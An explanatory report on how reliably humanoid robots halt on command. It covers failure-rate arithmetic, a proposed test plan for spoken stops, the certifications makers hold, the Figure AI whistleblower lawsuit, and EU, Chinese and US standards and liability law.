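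A high success rate can also be inadequate for a machine that is always moving. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. If one mistake in 1,000 were serious enough that someone had to stop the robot, there would be an emergency every ten days, and a stop that works 99 percent of the time would fail about once every three years in each home.

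Failures per attempt are a good measure of mishearing or losing balance, but engineers use failures per hour for parts that wear out. To show by testing alone that a stop fails less than once per million hours, a maker needs about three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and their software would probably change in that time. The result would only just reach performance level d. The maker would also have to keep triggering the stop throughout the test, because a broken stop looks the same as a working one until someone uses it.

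### When failures come together

A stop command works only if five conditions hold, including that the person is able to give it and that nobody has disabled the function. If each condition holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the stop works about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵ = 0.951).

The conditions may not be independent. The stop would work 99 percent of the time if they always failed at the same moments, and 95 percent if they never failed together. Overlapping failures therefore don't lower the stop's average success rate, and may raise it.

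The average is misleading, however, because people need the stop in unusual moments, when motor noise, an awkward posture and a frightened voice can all interfere with it at once. If each condition held only 90 percent of the time in emergencies, the stop would work 59 percent of the time. A test on a robot standing quietly wouldn't reveal this.

Overlapping failures also make backups less useful. Suppose a spoken stop and a phone app each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If every failure comes from a crash of a computer they share, both fail once in 100 times, so the backup adds nothing.

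### Why engineers prefer simple circuits

Nobody can run enough tests of a complete stop mechanism, so engineers build it from parts they can test and analyse separately. Suppose each of the two channels behind a red button fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours on average. To support that figure, engineers need about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test circuits can accumulate in just over four months.

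If the relay checks both channels daily and halts the robot when they disagree, the stop fails only if both channels fail on the same day. This has a probability of about (24 / 100,000)² per day, or 2.4 failures per billion hours. Confirming that rate by testing complete stops would take more than a billion hours.

This calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If 2 percent of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as water getting into the button, those failures alone occur about 200 times per billion hours, more than 80 times the original figure. A better seal would therefore help far more than a third channel.

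In a failure mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, work out what the robot would do in each case, and check that something would reveal the fault. They then cause the faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. They might cut a wire, hold a relay closed or freeze a computer to see whether the robot halts as predicted. A relay has few enough failure modes that engineers can test them all this way.

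Nobody can write a comparable list for a learned policy. The policy may fail on a particular combination of lighting, clutter and wording that no engineer has imagined, even when no part is broken. Components that can't be made simple, such as the balance controller and the speech recogniser, still need large numbers of trials.

### A test plan for a spoken "stop"

A maker, laboratory or consumer group could test Musk's 2022 idea by varying the conditions a household would meet. For example:

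| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Speakers | 60 people whose voices are new to the software, a third of them children, including various accents and speech impairments |
| Voice | Normal speech, a shout and a scream |
| Noise | Quiet, a television, a kitchen fan with a running tap, two people shouting |
| Distance | 0.5, 2 and 4 metres, and the next room |
| Posture | Standing, in mid-step, turning, on stairs, bending, leaning over a dummy |
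| Load | Nothing, two litres of cold water in a pan, the heaviest permitted load |
| Network | Connected, disconnected, lost during the command |
| Control | A learned policy, or a remote operator who keeps steering |

These settings make more than 311,000 combinations. Ten robots running nonstop would need about six weeks to try every combination once at two minutes per test, so it makes sense to test hearing and halting separately before testing them together.

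To test whether the robot hears commands, the team could hang it in a frame and play recorded commands through a loudspeaker while its motors run. At five seconds each, 10,000 commands would take about 14 hours, and no child would have to stand near the robot. To test whether the robot halts, the team could trigger the stop signal directly in 3,000 trials across different postures and loads. These trials should include the worst moments to stop, such as halfway through a step on the stairs. Padded dummies, some child-sized, would stand in for people.

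Another 1,000 trials should test everything together, with combinations drawn at random so that engineers can't favour the easy ones. These trials might show that the robot hears well while hanging in a frame but not while its feet are hitting a wooden floor.

The team should then inject about 20 faults, 30 times each. They could disconnect a microphone, freeze the main computer, make the tilt sensor drift or nearly drain the battery. Some faults will make a gentle halt impossible, so the team has to decide beforehand which outcomes are acceptable. For instance, a robot with a drifting tilt sensor might pass if it falls away from the dummy.

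The robots would also need to spend about 1,000 hours listening to ordinary household sound to measure false stops. Otherwise, a maker could get a perfect score by building a robot that halts at every noise.

After each update, the maker could run 300 trials of the complete stop, which would take one robot about ten hours. If all 300 succeed, the maker can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. That is enough to catch an update that badly damages the stop, but the maker would need to repeat the full plan after a major change to the recogniser or balance controller.

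The results would be most useful in this form:

| Measure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the end of the word until every part of the robot is still: the median, the slowest 1 percent and the slowest single trial |
| Distance moved | The farthest that the feet and either hand travelled after the command |
| Falls and drops | Number of each, with the posture and load |
| Misses | Commands that didn't produce a halt within two seconds, by age group, accent and noise |
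| False stops | Number per day of household sound |
| Unwanted restarts | Times the robot moved again before anyone reset it |

An average stopping time would hide the dangerous cases. If 990 stops take 0.78 seconds and ten take 3 seconds, the average is 0.8 seconds, but a robot walking at 1 metre per second could travel up to three metres during a 3-second stop. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News, Daniele Pucci, the head of Generative Bionics, similarly distinguished a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Misses need their own row because a command the robot ignores has no stopping time and would be left out of the average.

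Results for each group matter too. If a test has no misses in 3,000 commands but only 150 of those commands came from children, the upper bound on the miss rate for children is 2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent overall. The family with the four-year-old should use the higher figure.

### What makers have had certified

No humanoid maker appears to have published results like these by December 2026. The most informative published figures come from research papers and cover only a few trials, such as the 12 stops in the Siemens work cell and the 30 spoken stops on a Fourier GR2.

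Several makers have certificates or approvals. In *World's First* (2025), the Chinese company AiMOGA Robotics announced three European certifications for its humanoid Mornine, covering machinery safety, radio equipment, and cybersecurity and data protection. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, carried out the certification. AiMOGA calls Mornine the first humanoid with European certification of both hardware and software, but a certificate for software security isn't evidence that a learned policy behaves safely.

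China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland certified AgiBot's A3 Ultra in September 2026 for radio equipment and for electrical, mechanical and functional safety. The functional safety certificate is the most relevant to stopping, because it concerns whether protective functions work when needed. It probably covers an emergency-stop circuit, but a buyer would need to see the certified functions and test conditions to learn whether the robot stands, kneels or falls when someone presses the button.

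Agility instead had Digit inspected where it works. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, passed the robot in a field inspection at an online retailer's fulfilment site. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* describes a similar approval on a customer's production line. These inspections are useful because they examined a robot in a real workplace. However, Agility has kept earlier Digits behind barriers, and a fence can make a site acceptable even if the robot inside it might fall.

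Agility also lists six standards or families of standards that it built Digit "to comply with", including ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels. Without a certificate for each, compliance is the company's own claim. According to heise online, mobile robots that have to balance did not yet have safety standards like those for stationary machines when Agility improved Digit's safety.

| Robot | Outside check | What it covered | What a buyer still needs to know about stopping |
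|---|---|---|---|
| AiMOGA Mornine | TÜV Rheinland, 2025 | Machinery, radio, cybersecurity and data protection | Time to halt and how often the robot falls |
| AgiBot A3 Ultra | TÜV Rheinland, 2026 | Radio; electrical, mechanical and functional safety | Which stops are covered, and the posture after each |
| Agility Digit | An OSHA-recognised laboratory | Robots at customers' sites | Whether the approval depends on barriers |

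Tally, a wheeled robot that scans shop shelves while customers walk around it, is certified for a particular setting. The standard it meets, UL 3300, covers mechanical, electrical and software systems in busy public places. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Simbe Tally shelf-scanning robot achieves UL 3300 certification*, reports that an outside laboratory tested both the robot and its charging dock. Certifying a stop is much easier for a stable wheeled robot like Tally than for Digit.

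In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced an inspection lab that helps robot companies prepare for certification by other organizations. Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety* reports that the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab, confirming its competence and impartiality. Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into the system that detects people near Digit. Better detection could trigger a stop earlier, but it can't keep the robot from falling.

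### Why a maker might keep its results private

Publishing test results can make a careful maker look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company reports four falls in 1,000 stops and another reports none in 50. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.9 percent for the first company and 5.8 percent for the second, but many buyers will prefer the second robot. Without a shared test method, a company can also get better numbers by choosing flat floors and light loads.

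Legal risk is another understandable reason not to publish failures. After an accident, an injured person's lawyer could use a published list to argue that the maker knew about the danger. But an internal report can also come out in a lawsuit, and it may look worse if the company kept it from customers. Publishing at least lets the maker warn people which situations to avoid.

Companies may also worry that detailed results will help attackers or competitors, and that the figures will be out of date after the next update. The first worry justifies withholding some technical details, such as exactly which signal blocks a stop, but not the number of falls on stairs. To address the second, companies can publish the software version and test date with the figures.

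A shared test plan would remove the best of these excuses, because every maker's robot would face the same stairs and the same pan of water. Until one exists, a maker could have an independent laboratory choose the conditions and publish the results, including the failures.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

In late January 2025, Robert Gruendel, safety lead at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the company planned to publish quarterly safety reports with a list of failures. The centre was to test whether the robots stayed stable when still and when moving, recognised people and animals, and moved to avoid collisions. Gruendel also wanted certification to depend on the application, since a sensor that passes a test in an office may not work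 in a harsh factory. According to Culverhouse (2025), in *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*, Gruendel expected the centre to support an "industry bar-raising safety validation program".

Ten months later, on 21 November 2025, Gruendel sued Figure in the federal district court for Northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

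Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessments for its robots when he joined in autumn 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes his claim that chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved a safety roadmap but disliked written product requirements. If true, this would have made the robots harder to check, because a tester needs a written requirement to decide whether a stop passes.

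Gruendel says Adcock asked in early 2025 what it would take to put the robots in homes, then skipped the meeting about the resulting plan. Investors also saw a safety plan. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) reports Gruendel's allegation that the company weakened it after the funding round closed. Gruendel says he warned the company that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Gruendel says that in July 2025 he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot at 20 times the pain threshold, and calculated that they were more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door next to an employee, leaving a gash in the door about 6 millimetres deep. If his measurements are right, the robot's first blow could seriously injure someone before anyone pressed stop.

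Accounts of the emergency-stop allegation differ, and they leave unclear whether Figure's robots lacked a stop button or had a working one without a certificate, which would be much less alarming. In Gizmodo's account, Gruendel pushed for a stop button to protect employees working near the robots, and Figure first cooperated and then largely abandoned the effort. Kalil reports that Figure dropped an emergency-stop certification. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), from a French law firm, lists maintaining a certified emergency-stop system among Gruendel's recommendations. Gruendel separately alleges that Figure removed another physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

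Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction, which is hard to reconcile with its later explanation of poor performance. He also says he had received a $10,000 raise and a favourable review that summer. Figure could cite a LinkedIn post from June in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward approach", though the post was about the robot's battery and employees rarely criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

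When Kalil wrote about the lawsuit, Figure had not yet filed a response in court. Gruendel's claims remain allegations unless a court finds them true.

Even a ruling might not show how well the robots stop. According to DDG, one California law in the case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, and another presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. The employer can rebut that presumption. Either Gruendel or Figure could therefore win without proving whether the robots stop safely. A settlement might reveal even less. Figure's test records would be better evidence, and the company could publish them without waiting for the court.

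## What do standards and laws require?

Gruendel's lawsuit relies on employment law, which protects people who report a danger but doesn't require a robot to stop. Requirements for the robot itself come from technical standards and from laws on machinery, consumer goods and injuries. Committees of engineers, companies and officials write the standards, most of which are voluntary until a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract. A court can still use a voluntary standard to judge whether a robot's maker was careless.

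### Factories, homes and robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for factory robots. It has traditionally required an emergency stop that removes power from the motors, which suits an arm bolted in place. The new edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), applies only in industrial environments and excludes consumer products, as well as service robots in places open to the public. It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so complying with it doesn't show that a finished workplace is safe.

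Robots in homes come under ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry. ISO is replacing that edition with a standard for service robots in private and commercial settings. Voting on the full draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), closed in November 2024, but ISO had still not published the new edition in spring 2026.

None of these standards fully covered two-legged factory robots. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which Agility Robotics is helping to write. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in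 the absence of power". By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, so national standards bodies still had to vote on a later version before publication.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status | Does it cover a two-legged robot in a kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Current edition from 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, and service robots more broadly in the revision | 2014 edition, with a revision under way | Probably, as a mobile servant |
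| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance | Committee draft in mid-2026 | No |

Even in factories, ISO 25785-1 excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person always steers from a distance. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

The published scope of ISO 25785-1 doesn't settle whether a stopped robot should stand, kneel or lose power. It will be a type C standard, meaning one for a particular kind of machine, and type C standards take precedence where they differ from general ones such as ISO 13850. The committee writing it could therefore allow an emergency stop that keeps the motors on, which ISO 13850 forbids. If the committee requires the power to be cut, makers will have to lower the robot first.

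### Binding rules in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. With narrow exceptions, it requires an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The regulation's rules on operating modes and restarting resemble those in ISO 13850.

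Several other provisions relate to problems humanoids have already had. The machine must not drop anything it is holding if the power fails. Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation, as it did when the early Digit fell over. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, and the maker must provide for a five-year record of safety software uploaded after sale. That record would help an investigator determine whether an update had caused a stop function to fail.

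The regulation doesn't explicitly forbid an emergency stop that leaves the power on. The ban on these category 2 emergency stops comes from ISO 13850, which is voluntary. But if a maker follows a standard that the EU has officially listed for the purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A maker that departs from the standard has to make the whole safety case itself, including why a robot standing under the control of its own software is safe enough. ISO 25785-1 could eventually make this easier. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, shows that work on adopting it as a European standard began in March 2026.

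Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess any machine that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. A learned detector for the word "stop" might come under this rule, but a red button wired to a relay would not, even if a learned policy moved the robot's arms. Lawyers can argue about whether a neural network that no longer learns after sale is self-evolving. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep the main stop simple, but also an incentive to call a spoken stop a convenience rather than a safety function, to avoid outside assessment.

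The regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A maker could argue that a humanoid that washes dishes is such an appliance, like a robot vacuum. A regulator could reasonably reply that lawmakers didn't mean to include a machine that weighs as much as an adult. The electrical and radio equipment rules also require products to be safe, but they have no comparable section on emergency stops.

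The EU's AI Act, a separate law, comes closest to Musk's promise. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits a walking robot because it covers the state the robot ends up in. But it gives the power to stop the system to people assigned to oversee it, which doesn't include a dinner guest.

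Under the AI Act, AI inside a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product, or a safety component in it, needs an outside assessment under laws such as the Machinery Regulation. The Act originally required these products to comply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028, and lawmakers also debated leaving AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. A robot sold in early 2027 therefore doesn't have to meet Article 14 of the Act as a product of this kind.

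### China's off switch for emotions

China's industry ministry, MIIT, is planning nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), dated 2 December, invites comments on the plans until 9 December. The detailed requirements will come later.

The proposed ethics standard includes a one-click switch that would turn off a robot's emotional mode, which simulates feelings (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The ministry wants to limit "excessive emotional companionship" and keep robots from encouraging users to depend on them. The switch is easy to mistake for a stop button, but a robot with its emotional mode off could still move and, for example, carry a pan of hot water towards a child.

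A binding rule on stopping movement is more likely to appear in the proposed standards for mechanical and electrical safety. Another of the nine standards covers data recording and could require robots to keep the kind of log that the injured girl's family in Xiangyang repeatedly asked for. Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies know what is technically possible, but they would also have to comply with any strict limit they wrote.

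China's standard for physical emergency stops, GB/T 16754-2021, is identical to ISO 13850. The prefix GB/T marks a Chinese national standard that is recommended, not mandatory. The standards for personal care robots (GB/T 36530-2018) and household service robots (GB/T 41527-2022) are also recommended. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the household robot standard as working together with GB 4706.1, the general safety standard for household appliances.

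A voluntary standard from a Chinese industry association is more specific about homes and care homes. *应用于生活支援场景的服务机器人安全设计规范* (2025), which Chongqing University proposed, draws on standards for emergency stops, Chinese speech recognition and speaker identification. A spoken stop would need at least the emergency-stop and speech-recognition standards, but drawing on them doesn't necessarily mean the document requires a robot to halt when someone shouts.

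Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese safety framework that includes emergency-stop mechanisms and a "minimum risk condition". If a robot loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation, it should freeze or slowly lower its arms. The article presents these as requirements, though a framework for organising future standards probably doesn't bind makers by itself. Freezing also depends on a working balance controller, and lowering the arms could be a mistake if the robot is holding a pan.

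China's first six national standards specifically for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) calls them recommended. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the figures:

| Subject | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 metres per second, as advice |
| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 metre per second |
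| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 a second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Success at grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90 percent |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85 percent |

The speed limit would help bystanders most. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot would travel less than 0.8 metres before a person holding a remote could stop it, about half as far as at 1 metre per second. The other figures mostly measure how well the robot performs tasks. A robot could meet the standard while failing to grasp one rigid object in ten, so meeting it is weak evidence that the robot can safely handle a pan of hot water.

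Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports a draft plan for more standards, covering testing, safety governance and other subjects. Foreign rules also affect Chinese makers. 出口商品技术指南 (2026), a commerce ministry guide, puts China's 2025 robot exports at $1.74 billion, up 52 percent from the year before.

Under Chinese law, a voluntary standard can become binding on a company that publicly declares it follows the standard. The Standardization Law has companies disclose the standards their products follow, and they can be liable if the products fall short. A maker that declares its robot meets GB/T 16754 therefore takes on an obligation that a competitor without such a declaration may not have.

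### Workplaces and homes in the United States

American rules differ sharply between work and home. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specific to robots, but its general machine rules apply to them. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. If an employer knows that a humanoid can fall on people and does nothing, OSHA could act even without a humanoid standard. A voluntary standard can help OSHA show that the industry recognised the hazard and that a practical remedy existed.

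OSHA generally requires workers to isolate a machine from its power source before servicing it if it could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. A push button, such as a stop button, doesn't count as isolation. Workers also have to release or restrain any dangerous stored energy. A standing humanoid stores energy because its body is off the floor, so a technician may have to secure it in a frame as well as disconnect the battery.

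These duties fall mainly on employers. For products used at home, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if they are dangerous, but it doesn't approve ordinary products before sale. Makers, importers and sellers have to tell the Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A maker whose robots repeatedly ignored "stop" and hurt people would probably have to report the problem. The system depends heavily on companies recognising defects, and someone may be injured before they do.

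The commission can write mandatory standards, but the law directs it to rely on a voluntary standard when that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. A weak voluntary standard therefore shouldn't block a mandatory one, but showing that it is weak requires injury data, and there is hardly any for home humanoids.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

A maker's claims about its robot can create legal duties even where no standard requires a stop. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces the act, considers whether a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement says that a robot stops whenever anyone says "stop", the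 maker should already have test results that support both "whenever" and "anyone".

Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. A buyer could instead claim that the maker or seller broke an express warranty, which is a statement of fact or a promise about the goods that forms part of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. But opinions and general praise don't count, and the sales contract may state that earlier promises aren't part of the deal.

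Investors can sue over a false statement that affected the share price, but they must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless, and that the statement caused their losses. Federal law also protects companies' forward-looking statements, including product plans, if the company attached meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. A person hurt by a robot gets nothing from a successful investor suit unless they also owned shares.

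The wording therefore makes a large difference. These are illustrations, and a court would also consider the context:

| Statement | What kind of claim it is | How easily someone could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "A stop chip would be important" | An opinion about design | Hardly at all |
| "Our robot will always be loyal to you" | Vague praise | Hardly at all |
| "Our next robot will stop when told" | A prediction | With difficulty, unless the speaker knew it was untrue |
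| "We are designing a stop button" | A fact about current work | If nobody was working on one and the statement misled people |
| "This robot stops when anyone says 'stop'" | A fact about a product | Fairly easily, if it appeared in the sales material and proved false |

Musk's April 2022 remark is close to the top row, and his September statement that Tesla was designing safeguards into Optimus is close to the fourth. Someone who buys an Optimus years later would still find it hard to show that either remark was part of the bargain, especially if the website describes different controls.

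Courts have good reason to be lenient about companies' predictions. If every change of plan broke the law, engineers would stop discussing unfinished designs, and the public would learn less about them. But a company can benefit for years from a reassuring statement about a future product without ever having to make it true. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking a company to state, when sales begin, which of its earlier safety promises the product fulfils.

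EU law goes further in one respect, because under the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, public statements by the seller or maker help determine what a consumer can reasonably expect. A statement doesn't bind the seller if the seller can show that it was corrected in a comparable way before the sale or that it couldn't have influenced the decision to buy. Musk's later remarks about buttons and phones don't clearly withdraw the spoken command, so a European buyer could argue that it was reasonable to expect one.

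### One injury, three legal systems

Suppose that in June 2027 a family's new humanoid robot is carrying a pan of hot water across the kitchen. A dinner guest shouts "stop!" The robot keeps walking, bumps into her and scalds her arm. The product page said that the robot stops when anyone tells it to. She wants compensation from the maker.

In the EU, someone injured by a robot could claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. They have to prove that the robot was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

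The maker probably has the best evidence, in the robot's logs. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

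The product page matters because the way a maker presents a product affects the safety people can expect. If the maker advertised a spoken stop, a robot that ignored the guest's "stop" looks like it malfunctioned. If the maker advertised only a red button, the robot may have worked as designed, and the guest would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a home robot to respond to a shout. That argument seems reasonable but is harder to win.

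American law varies by state. Ohio's product liability law, for example, treats a product as defective if it doesn't match the maker's factual statement about its safety, even if the maker wasn't careless or dishonest in making that statement. However, courts have generally expected the injured person to have relied on the statement, and an injured guest may never have seen the product page.

Ohio's warranty law may help her more. It extends a seller's warranty to guests in the buyer's home if the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect them. If the maker sold the robot directly, its promise to the family could protect her too. She could also claim that the design was defective, but she would have to show that a practical and technically feasible alternative existed. A competitor's robot with a working spoken stop would be strong evidence of one. Her lawyers can demand the logs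 and test records before trial, although experts who can interpret them are expensive.

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and she could claim against either the producer or the seller. She would generally have to show the defect, her injury and the link between them, while the producer would have to prove any defence. Chinese law defines a defect partly as an unreasonable danger and partly by reference to safety standards, so a mandatory humanoid standard requiring a motion stop would help her. However, the current projects are unlikely to produce one that applies by June 2027.

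Chinese consumer law requires goods to match the quality a business advertises. For some durable goods, the business also bears the burden of proof in a dispute over a defect that appears within six months. These rules mainly protect consumers who buy or use the product, so the family could invoke them more easily than the guest.

| | European Union | Ohio | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the guest have to prove carelessness? | No | No, for the claims described here | No |
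| Who has to prove the defect? | The guest, unless the court presumes it | The guest | Generally the guest |
| How can she get the logs? | By court order, and refusal counts against the maker | Her lawyers can demand them before trial | A court can order the maker to produce them |
| Does the promise matter? | Yes, as part of what people can expect | Yes, as a statement about safety or a warranty | Yes, though more clearly for the buyer |

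In each place, a clear sentence on the product page helps her more than an old interview. She also has to prove that she said "stop" and that the robot could have halted in time. If it was half a metre away when she shouted, even a perfect spoken stop would have been too late, and the maker could argue that its broken promise didn't cause the burn. She could reply that the robot shouldn't have come so close with hot water. That claim is about the design and doesn't depend on the promise.

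### Whether to require stop tests now

Under liability law, people can get compensation only after an injury, and only if they can prove their case. A mandatory test before sale could prevent some of the injuries. It would also protect guests and children, who have no say in which robot a household buys. If all makers had to use the same test, they would lose their best excuses for keeping results private.

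E Lei is responsible for standards at the Beijing humanoid innovation centre that led work on one of the six Chinese standards. E told Beijing Daily that traditional industries usually mass-produce first and add standards gradually, but that a young industry benefits from early guidance. E described the required figures as minimums and said the standards don't limit which technical approach a maker takes. A stop test could likewise measure how long the robot takes to halt and whether it falls, without requiring a chip, a button or a learned monitor.

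The best argument for waiting is that an early rule could require the wrong thing. If lawmakers copied the factory rule and demanded an immediate power cut, walking robots would fall when stopped. A 0.3-second limit on stopping time could also make them fall, by forcing them to brake too hard. Nobody has the accident data to set a sensible pass mark for robots in homes. Makers would also design for the test, perhaps neglecting situations it leaves out.

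The burden of testing is a weaker objection. Ten robots could complete the spoken-stop test plan outlined earlier in less than a week of running time, not counting preparation and repairs. That would be hard for a startup with three prototypes, but a modest burden for a company that ships thousands of robots. A rule would also have to say which updates require a new test.

Delaying a rule that requires a separate stop circuit would make the rule harder to introduce. Once makers have sold large numbers of robots without the circuit, adding it would require a recall, and companies would lobby hard against the rule.

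A sensible first step would be to require a common test and the publication of every result, with a pass mark only for basic functions such as staying stopped until someone resets the robot. Buyers and insurers could then compare robots, and engineers could still try standing, kneeling or sitting as the safe state. Regulators could set limits for falls and stopping times once they had results from several designs. They should probably start with robots that carry hot liquids, since even a robot that stops perfectly can spill them.
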